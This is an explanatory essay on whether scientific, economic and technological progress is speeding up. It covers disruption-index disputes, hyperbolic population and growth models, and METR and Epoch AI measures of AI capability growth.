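The score runs from −1 to 1. A paper with *F* = 60, *B* = 20 and *R* = 120 scores 40/200, or 0.2. The idea is that later researchers who cite a paper but not its sources no longer need those sources.

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the disruption index to 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and to 3.9 million patents, and found that average scores had dropped by around 90%, to nearly zero (Curry and Waltman, 2026, *Disruption eruption*). The study also found that the number of highly disruptive papers each year had stayed about constant, although newspapers reported that science was running out of breakthroughs. *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (2023) attributes most of the fall in the average to dilution by an exponentially growing number of papers. In a simple average, a paper with two citations and a score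 of −1 cancels out one with a thousand citations and a score of +1.

Holst and colleagues argue that the decline comes from faulty data. If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. A bug in plotting software left about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score out of the original charts of score distributions, though they still counted in the averages. Such entries became rarer over time. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also checked by hand 100 papers and 100 patents that supposedly had no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had some.

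Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the critics' data are worse. Holst and colleagues could not get the commercial database used in the original study of papers, so they did much of their work with a free one. Park and colleagues found that the free database includes millions of editorials, obituaries and book reviews, and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers checked by hand, 48 also appear in the commercial database, which listed the references correctly for 45. Some important papers do cite nothing, including the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen that led to the idea of quantum entanglement, so deleting every paper without references removes real cases of disruption.

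Park and colleagues then applied the critics' statistical model, which treats works without references separately, to the original data. The average score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. This decline is real but far smaller than the one in the headlines, since the original average for the physical sciences had fallen by 0.36. More of the decline in patents remained. Their average score fell by 0.155 from 1980 to 2010, compared with an original drop of 0.24 in computing and communications. *Nature* published the critique in August 2026 under a title with the limited claim that data errors "can partially drive" the decline, but VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, announced that almost all of it disappears.

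Even with good data, longer reference lists lower disruption scores, as Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) show in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. When everyone cites more, more papers cite any given older work, and *R* grows. If *R* triples from 120 to 360 in the example above, and those who cite the paper behave as before, the paper's score drops from 0.2 to 0.09. Publishing habits explain part of the gap between Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, which has 6 references and scores 0.96 on one version of the index, and the 2001 paper on the human genome, which has 452 references and scores slightly below zero.

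After allowing for such changes, Petersen and colleagues found almost no trend from 1995 to 2015 and a slight rise after 2005. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues object that the steepest decline came before 1990 and that Petersen's team left out papers with fewer than ten references, which may include many disruptive papers. Both points are fair, but they also mean that the evidence for a decline is weakest in the most recent years.

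Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index. They ranked countries by the share of papers with a positive score, using data from another study that had used the index. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China had 26.9%. A paper can get a respectable score of 0.33 from only three later works, if two cite it alone and the third cites it along with one of its references. Park and colleagues can answer that Nobel-winning papers and landmark patents do score well above average. So the index seems to capture something about major work, but differences between averages may reflect citation customs more than discoveries.

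### The wording of patents

Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy scored American patents since 1840 by comparing their texts instead of counting citations. A patent scores highly if its wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, as would happen if it introduced terms that other inventors then took up. They call the top 10% breakthroughs and count them relative to the population. Their index, published in 2021, has three high periods. Electricity and transport drove it in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980.

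Recent decades therefore look inventive, though not unprecedentedly so, and the last wave covers the same years in which Park and colleagues found patents becoming less disruptive. Studies of patent texts and studies of citations have each produced evidence on both sides. Wu and colleagues cite a separate text-based study in which the average disruptive potential of American patents fell to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), which corrects the citation data, finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology. By either method, the average patent can become less original while the number of outstanding ones grows, and that number matters more for judging whether a period is extraordinary.

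Kelly's index cannot detect a decline that affects all patents, because Kelly and colleagues correct for changes in language over the decades by subtracting each year's average score before choosing the breakthroughs. The index also needs years of later patents for comparison, so it is of little use for judging inventions of the 2020s.

Wu and colleagues collected 105 studies of trends in disruptiveness, and a large majority report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are co-authors of this inventory, but it includes results that don't rely on citation databases, on cars, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints. Some of these suggest a more mundane explanation for the decline, which is that early work in any field has few predecessors to resemble. Each of the four phone makers in one study was most disruptive with its first product lines, and the prints became less disruptive overall but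 not within individual schools. Young fields can also become more disruptive. One study found that AI research papers did so after 2014, though another found that AI patents became less disruptive.

### Lists of milestones

The most direct approach is to count great discoveries. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner took about 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873 and by Huebner's time had fallen back to its level around the year 1600.

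Much of the decline in the rate comes from dividing by population. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2000, so the yearly number of entries would have had to quadruple as well to keep the rate level. Most of the added people lived in poor countries and had little chance to do research. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, also find that across many measures of progress, per-head figures tend to slow while totals do well. A historian writing a book of fixed length also can't give the twentieth century four times as many entries as the nineteenth, however much was discovered in it, and may not yet know which recent work will matter.

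Using a different list shifts the peak by most of a century. Peter Cauwels and Didier Sornette used two other reference works to count exceptional scientists in physics and the life sciences. Clancy reports that the number of these scientists relative to population rose until about 1950 and then fell. Cauwels and Sornette tried to correct for discoveries whose importance was not yet clear when their sources ended in 2008, but no such correction can be certain.

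The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil reached the opposite conclusion in the same year as Huebner. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he combined fifteen lists of major events, from the origin of life through the first cities to the personal computer. He plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago it happened, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fell close to a straight line that sloped down towards the present, which he took as evidence that change has been accelerating for billions of years.

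Compilers who remember recent events better than older ones would produce the same line. Suppose they remember ten events from between 1 and 10 years ago, ten from between 10 and 100 years ago, and ten from between 100 and 1,000 years ago. The gaps between events then grow in proportion to the events' age, and the chart shows a straight line even if important events happened at a constant rate. Compilers in 1500 with the same habits would have drawn the same line, with the acceleration peaking in 1500. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber noticed a similar pattern in history and warned that it might be an illusion of this kind. Kurzweil's result could still be partly right, since farming and writing are recent compared with the age of life, but the chart does not distinguish acceleration from the forgetting of older events.

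Huebner and Kurzweil both had trouble judging recent events, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether progress is slowing or accelerating. A cautious historian leaves out recent work until its importance is clear, which makes progress seem to slow. Someone listing the steps that led to the present includes the computer and the internet but merges centuries of ancient invention into one entry, so progress seems to accelerate sharply.

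Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, had gathered most of the lists that Kurzweil used. He defined a milestone's importance as the change in complexity it brought multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones are equally important, those closer together must have brought larger changes. The acceleration therefore depends on assuming that the personal computer mattered as much as the origin of life. Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-shaped curve to the data and preferred the S-shaped one, which put the peak rate of change at about the present. He therefore expected change to start slowing, while Kurzweil expected it to become explosive. Modis's forecast deserves no more trust than Kurzweil's, since it relies on the same lists, but their disagreement shows that the lists do little to settle whether change will speed up or slow down.

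### Comparing Nobel prizes

In 2018, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen tried to avoid choosing the discoveries themselves by using Nobel prizes. They showed scientists pairs of prize-winning discoveries in their own field and asked which was more important. In physics, 93 researchers at leading universities judged 1,370 pairs. They gave the highest ratings to discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, the years of general relativity and quantum mechanics, and mostly lower ratings to later ones. In chemistry and medicine, ratings improved at most slightly in the second half of the century. Clancy concludes that, for discoveries since the 1940s, there is no clear evidence that scientists prefer the more recent ones.

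Collison and Nielsen compared this with the huge growth in the number of scientists and in research spending, and concluded that each discovery of a given importance now takes far more people and money. Their survey supports Bloom and colleagues on that point with quite different evidence. It is less informative about total progress, because the number of prizes does not grow with science. If three great discoveries a year became thirty, the survey would still compare only the handful that won. Computer science and most of engineering have no Nobel prize. Older discoveries also have an advantage, because textbooks have made them famous and later research has had time to build on them.

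The prizes also come later than they used to. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% went to discoveries from the preceding twenty years; the share is now closer to 50%. The longer delay could mean that recent work is less impressive, but a committee that picks a few winners a year from a growing stock of worthy candidates would fall behind even if science were speeding up.

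## How does the modern period compare with the last ten thousand years?

Researchers who compare the ancient world with the present mostly use population, because there were no patents or Nobel prizes to count in ancient times. Until about 1800, most people lived close to subsistence, and better tools or crops increased the population more than they made people richer. Population is therefore a rough measure of technology for most of history. World population rose from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to about 600 million in 1700 and 8 billion today.

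Hardly anyone doubts that the last three centuries stand out, but researchers disagree about whether this period continued an acceleration that began thousands of years ago or broke with what came before. The answer affects what to expect next, because a trend that has been speeding up for ten thousand years might keep speeding up.

### Infinity on Friday the 13th

In 1960, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the world population is a little over 8 billion.

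Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the way a population affects its own growth. Animals that compete for food grow more slowly as they become crowded, which produces an S-shaped curve. People can communicate and cooperate, so the three engineers supposed that a larger population would cope better with nature and grow at a higher percentage rate. If *N* is the population and *c* is a constant, the simplest version is

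d*N*/d*t* = *cN*²

Dividing both sides by *N*² gives (1/*N*²) d*N*/d*t* = *c*. The left side is the speed at which 1/*N* falls. So 1/*N* drops by the same amount every year and must reach zero at some date *t*₀. At any earlier date *t*, 1/*N* equals *c*(*t*₀ − *t*), and therefore

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)

where *K* is 1/*c*. This is hyperbolic growth. Population grows 1% a year when 100 years are left and 2% a year when 50 are left, and each doubling takes half of the remaining time.

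Von Foerster and colleagues raised the bracket to a power and estimated that power from the data. The best fit was 0.99, close to the simple version's 1, with *K* at 179 billion and *t*₀ at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. According to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

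The table compares the formula's results with the actual figures. The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the one for 2023 comes from Yakovenko. Those for 2000 and 2020 are approximate.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% |
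| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 | 26% |

For three decades there were more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population fell below the prediction in the 1990s, and by 2020 the formula required a biologically impossible growth rate. The actual growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

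TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained that von Foerster used the equation to warn about accelerating growth and wanted to hold births down, for instance by taxing families with more than two children. He did not expect the population to become infinite. The formula also fails for the distant past, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

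Between those extremes, it matched the population estimates well, with a typical error of about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. So a trend can last for two thousand years, through several technological revolutions, and then fail within forty years.

### A break around 1700

If population growth is hyperbolic, a plot of 1/*N* against time is a straight line. Yakovenko, a physicist, drew that plot with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. The line for about 1700 to 2000, if extended, would reach zero in 2030, which means an infinite population close to von Foerster's date. The line just before 1700 is only a quarter as steep and would reach zero in 3130. Since 2000 the plot has been levelling off. Von Foerster had fitted a single curve to two periods with different growth patterns.

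Growth was slower still from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, when population doubled about every 1,900 years at a nearly constant rate. It then gradually sped up. Yakovenko calculates that if the trend before 1700 had continued, there would now be about 0.8 billion people, a tenth of the actual number. At the peak growth rate, reached in 1968, population would double in 33 years, so one person could live through a doubling that once took about 1,900 years.

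Yakovenko attributes the break to industrialisation and fossil fuels, because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. But two quantities that both rise steeply will look alike whatever the cause, and the faster growth began decades before steam engines were common. Fossil fuels surely mattered later.

Yakovenko's forecast is weaker than his account of past growth. He replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, whereas the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. The world had 8.06 billion people in 2023, so at 0.8% annual growth it would have passed his peak in early 2026. The symmetrical rise and fall comes from a formula for avoiding infinity, not from a model of births and deaths.

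### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and colleagues had only a loose idea of why larger populations should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer derived the same equation from two assumptions. The first, from Malthus, is that people multiply until income per head falls to a fixed level, so the available technology limits the population. The second is that every person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone else can use an idea without using it up.

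Let *p* be population and *A* the level of technology. Output is *Ap*ᵅ, where α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the one before. If land accounts for a third of output, α is two thirds, and a 1% improvement in technology can support 3% more people. Technology grows at the rate *gp*, where *g* is each person's inventiveness. Population therefore grows at the rate

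*gp* / (1 − α)

which is proportional to population itself, as in von Foerster's equation.

Kremer checked this against population estimates going back a million years. Population growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, 0.073% from then until 1600, and about 2% in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, annual growth was roughly half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

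The end of the last ice age allowed a second test. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more advanced when Europeans reconnected them after 1492, and they were. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmanians lacked the spear-throwers and stone tools with handles that mainland Australians had, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. If the ranking were due to chance alone, the technology of the four regions still inhabited would match their order of size one time in 24.

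Four regions are a small sample, though, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size. Kremer's model also reproduced the Old World's density only when he assumed about six times as much inventiveness as his population figures imply. Even then, its estimate for the Americas was less than a sixth of the actual density.

Kremer's fuller model also explains why population growth stopped accelerating. As technology improves faster, population has to grow faster to keep incomes down, but there is a limit to how fast it can grow. Once technology outpaced population, incomes rose, and richer parents chose to have fewer children. New ideas then raised incomes instead of population, which broke the feedback loop in which more people produced more ideas and more ideas supported more people. In most of the world, population growth slowed because of prosperity, rather than the hunger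 or overcrowding that pessimists in 1960 had expected.

Kremer discusses Charles Jones's version of the model, in which each percentage gain in technology takes more researchers than the last. Technology can then grow at a steady rate only if population keeps growing. As population growth falls, technical progress should eventually slow unless a larger share of people do research or something other than people starts producing ideas.

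### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson proposed that history consists of a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted three such periods to estimates of world output over two million years.

| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years |
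| Farming | 4856 BCE | 909 years |
| Industry | 2020 CE | 6.3 years |

Hanson's formula has industry's contribution overtaking farming's only in 2020, which looks odd. The date is so late because the formula lets a new mode either replace the old one sharply or blend with it gradually. Farming replaced hunting sharply because the two competed for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other and so blended very gradually. A simpler version adds up four exponentials with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and the last two start to dominate in 1730 and 1903. Both versions fit the data with an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola.

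Hanson estimated that farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. If another mode appears and the jump is of similar size, the new doubling time would be 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, down from 6.3 years under industry. He thought such a change would likely come within a century, perhaps when computers can replace most human labour. In a later version, he describes the evidence for this as weak and speaks of doubling times in days.

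Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and the model has not predicted recent growth well. In 2020 the model treats the two modes as equally important, so its growth rate is the average of theirs, or a doubling about every twelve years. The world economy took 19 years to double up to 2019. Timing was also a problem when Hanson refitted the model with data only up to 1900, which put the crossover at about 2060. The refitted model predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, and the simpler four-part version predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

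### One accelerating curve with random shocks

David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy in 2020, returned to modeling growth as a single accelerating curve, but added random variation. He used estimates of gross world product, the world economy's total output, which rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, adjusted for inflation.

Growth accelerates in this kind of model because people invest some of their output in technology. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1 and output is 1 a year. If investment doubles all four within a generation, the extra labour, capital and skills double output, and the better technology doubles it again, to 4. People can then invest four times as much, so each of the four gains 4 and reaches 6, and output becomes 6 × 6, or 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

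Random events, such as plagues and lucky inventions, also push output up or down in Roodman's model, and their effects carry forward. Simulated histories with the same starting point can therefore reach explosive growth thousands of years apart. In one of twenty simulations, growth exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not by 5000 CE. When Roodman started the simulations from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

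That range accounts for random events and imprecise estimates, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman tested for this by fitting the model only to the data before a given date and simulating what came next. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. All four values since 1990 were unusually low. If the model were right, the results would have been spread evenly across the percentiles. So nineteenth-century growth outpaced even a trend that was already accelerating, and growth since 1990 has been slower than that trend would suggest.

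Roodman takes the model's projection of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that matters more as growth speeds up. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, output in the model exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that the long-run path is unstable, and that if the old pattern resumes, AI is the most plausible cause, since it could provide the additional researchers that population growth no longer does.

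### How much the early data can show

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman use largely the same early figures, so their results provide little independent confirmation of one another. Estimates of output before 1800 are mostly population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income. Kremer and Hanson both rely on population figures from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and Roodman starts from the same figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE. In a passage that Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones jokingly admit that they occasionally made numbers up.

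Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* is the most thorough critique of these numbers. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also found that newer archaeological data provide very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. He argues that a single transition in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

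The early acceleration in population growth is sensitive to errors in the estimates. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so the doubling time falls from about 1,850 years in the first period to 1,130 in the second. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, which is 50% higher, the doubling time instead rises from about 1,670 years to 2,030, meaning that growth slowed. Errors of that size are quite possible because only a few states counted their people.

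A commenter who replied to Garfinkel accepted this point but still preferred smooth acceleration. A model with three growth rates has more numbers to adjust than a single curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Growth also kept rising for centuries after 1500, which a single sharp jump cannot explain. Another commenter thought that specific causes, such as the start of farming, made jumps more believable. Because the early data are so poor, the choice between jumps and smooth acceleration depends heavily on which one seemed more likely beforehand.

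English records are much better than ancient population estimates, and they suggest that growth rose in steps. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity growth began around 1600 and rose to 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. If land accounts for a third of output, Kremer's figures imply that technology should already have been improving by roughly 0.7% per decade before 1600, which adds up to more than a quarter over the 350 years that Bouscasse and colleagues study before that date. They found no improvement in those years. This counts against smooth acceleration, although one small country that suffered repeated plagues represents the world poorly.

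Bouscasse and colleagues also find that much of the faster output growth in the Industrial Revolution came from land becoming less important in production, rather than from faster productivity growth. In Kremer's equation, population growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by land's share of output. If that share drops from a third to a tenth, the same rate of technological growth can support more than three times the population growth. Part of the modern take-off may therefore have happened because production depended less on farmland, without people becoming more inventive.

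### Why growth at this rate cannot last

Whether past growth was smooth or came in steps, growth at the modern rate has to be temporary. Hanson has made this argument, and the writer Holden Karnofsky later popularised it. At 2% a year, output in 10,000 years would be about 10⁸⁶ times what it is today. Our galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support more than 10¹⁶ economies the size of today's world economy. Output would reach one such economy per atom in about 8,100 years.

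Space travel would not change this, because nothing can travel more than 10,000 light years in 10,000 years, and the galaxy is about ten times that wide. Output measures value, and a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one, so nobody can calculate the exact limit. But people would have to value what they got from a single atom more than ten million billion times as highly as everything the world now produces in a year.

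If growth is additive, as Philippon argues, the absurd numbers never arise. An economy that gained 2% of today's output every year would be 201 times its present size after 10,000 years. But its growth rate would fall below 0.2% within five centuries, so growth of 2% a year is temporary in this case too.

Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* dates the modern phase to roughly the last 200 years and calls it by far the fastest. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, so this phase makes up about a thousandth of our past. If humanity survives for a long time, the phase will be a small part of our future as well. It could end in a gradual slowdown or a collapse, or growth could speed up first and reach its limits sooner. Hanson points out that if output doubled every two years, twenty doublings, more than any earlier growth mode managed, would take only forty years.

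The argument shows that the age of fast growth is extraordinary, but it applies equally to every century in that age. Growth of 2% a year could continue for about eighty more centuries before the economy reached one present-day world economy per atom. An economist could have made the same calculation in 1900, and could make it again in 2500 if growth continues. Singling out the present century requires evidence that growth is about to change again, and long-run curves provide little. Von Foerster's date has passed, Hanson's forecast is based on only two past jumps in growth, and Roodman's date of 2047 depends on a trend that the economy has lagged behind since 1990.

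A large recent share of a total doesn't show that the present is unusual either, because steady exponential growth produces one in any period, as with Price's living scientists. For example, half of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide between 1700 and 2023 came after 1987. The rate of population growth, however, peaked clearly in the 1960s, making that decade the most unusual of the last ten thousand years on that measure.

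## How fast are the capabilities of AI systems growing?

Long-run growth curves can't show whether growth is about to change again, so the claim that the present is exceptional depends heavily on AI. Researchers measure AI progress by giving AI systems, usually called *models*, a set of tasks and recording which tasks they complete. By these measures, the best models have improved very fast since 2019 and probably faster since 2024. The clearest gains are in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

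### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known measure is the *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method.

METR collects tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. It pays people with the right skills to do them and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of each task. (If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) The model then attempts every task several times.

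The last step, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. It can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, a 50% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. Its 50% horizon is an hour, but its 80% horizon is only 15 minutes.

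A one-hour horizon means that the model can do half of the test tasks that take people an hour, though the model itself may finish them in minutes. The figure applies only to tasks like those in the test, not to everything people do in an hour.

### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It had grown from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

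The table gives later estimates. The first five come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
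| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR published its newest estimates in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the rate METR first reported.

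The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. This pattern suggests acceleration, but the later estimates cover few models and depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set, the estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

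The data are weakest for long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 had also solved most of the test, which made the interval for its result wide. Later in the year, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had reached "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying this was near the upper end of what its tasks could measure. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR again had to estimate how long people would take.

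*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to another benchmark and finds that time horizons double every 4.8 months, which is close to METR's figures. But it estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at 38 hours, three times METR's estimate. The growth rate therefore seems more trustworthy than any claim that AI can do "a week of work".

Comparing the growth rate of AI time horizons across years assumes that each doubling in the time a task takes humans means the same increase in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, finds that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a notable kink for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. The best models passed through that range between 2023 and early 2025, so a doubling in those years may not have meant the same improvement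 as a doubling before or after.

### An index of many benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Most benchmarks stop being useful once models score near 100%, so researchers replace them, and few benchmarks cover both old and new models. The research organisation Epoch AI links many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method resembles grading pupils who sat different exams. A statistical model gives each AI model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts the score as

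score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all known scores. Suppose that an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, while a new model scores 90% on it and 20% on a hard one. If *a* is the same for both benchmarks, the old model should score about 3% on the hard one, even if nobody ever ran that test. Models that took several benchmarks provide the links between those that took only one.

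Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Epoch AI's trend data, the top score has risen 14 points a year since the first of these came out in September 2024, compared with 6 among models without this training. In 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures, including METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests, and found it in three.

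The slower early period is the less certain half of this comparison, since Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are unreliable. Published scores since then fit a steady pace. Epoch AI's list put the leading model of November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154. By the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A gain of 12 points in about ten months is 14 points a year, so models available to the public show one acceleration in 2024 and no clear second one. (Epoch AI recalculates its scores as new results come in, so this comparison is rough.)

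ECI has grown linearly and METR's horizon exponentially, though both measure largely the same models. At recent rates, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of 4 or 5 ECI points. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each unit represents the same improvement, the way each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. If so, neither trend is the true shape of progress, and whether AI is improving exponentially depends on the chosen scale. An acceleration that appears on several scales, as the one in 2024 does, is harder to dismiss, but a scale that stretches out high scores could still make steady progress look like acceleration.

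### Compute and algorithms

The main inputs to AI progress have more natural units than capabilities do. One input is *training compute*, the number of calculations used to build a model. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. They also estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is equivalent to multiplying the available compute by about 2.8 each year.

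Multiplying the two gives the growth of *effective compute*, the amount of compute that would have been needed with the old algorithms. On those estimates, it grew 11- to 14-fold a year. By comparison, under Moore's law in its usual form, the number of transistors on a chip grows by about 40% a year. Training compute grows much faster because companies buy more chips and run them for longer, as well as buying better ones. Spending can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever, so growth in training compute has to slow at some point unless chips improve much faster.

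The estimate of algorithmic progress is less direct, because researchers infer it from how much compute different models needed to reach the same score. Like total factor productivity, it includes everything the measured inputs don't explain.

### Results that came early

Trends are most informative when someone has used them to forecast a result in advance. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by November the time horizon was about a working week, at the top of the range Cotra had thought likely.

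In a less familiar test, models must answer without writing out any reasoning. Researchers using data up to April 2026 made a median forecast that the time horizon for such answers could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes for that model already, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour because the model solved nearly everything in the test. Even 8 minutes is longer than the forecast for 2028.

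In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has repeatedly revised its estimate of how fast AI is improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks doubled every eight months. Three months later it cut the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks done with 80% reliability, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two newer models then exceeded that trend too. The tests behind these estimates limit how much computing a model may use on each task, and the institute has found that raising such limits changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

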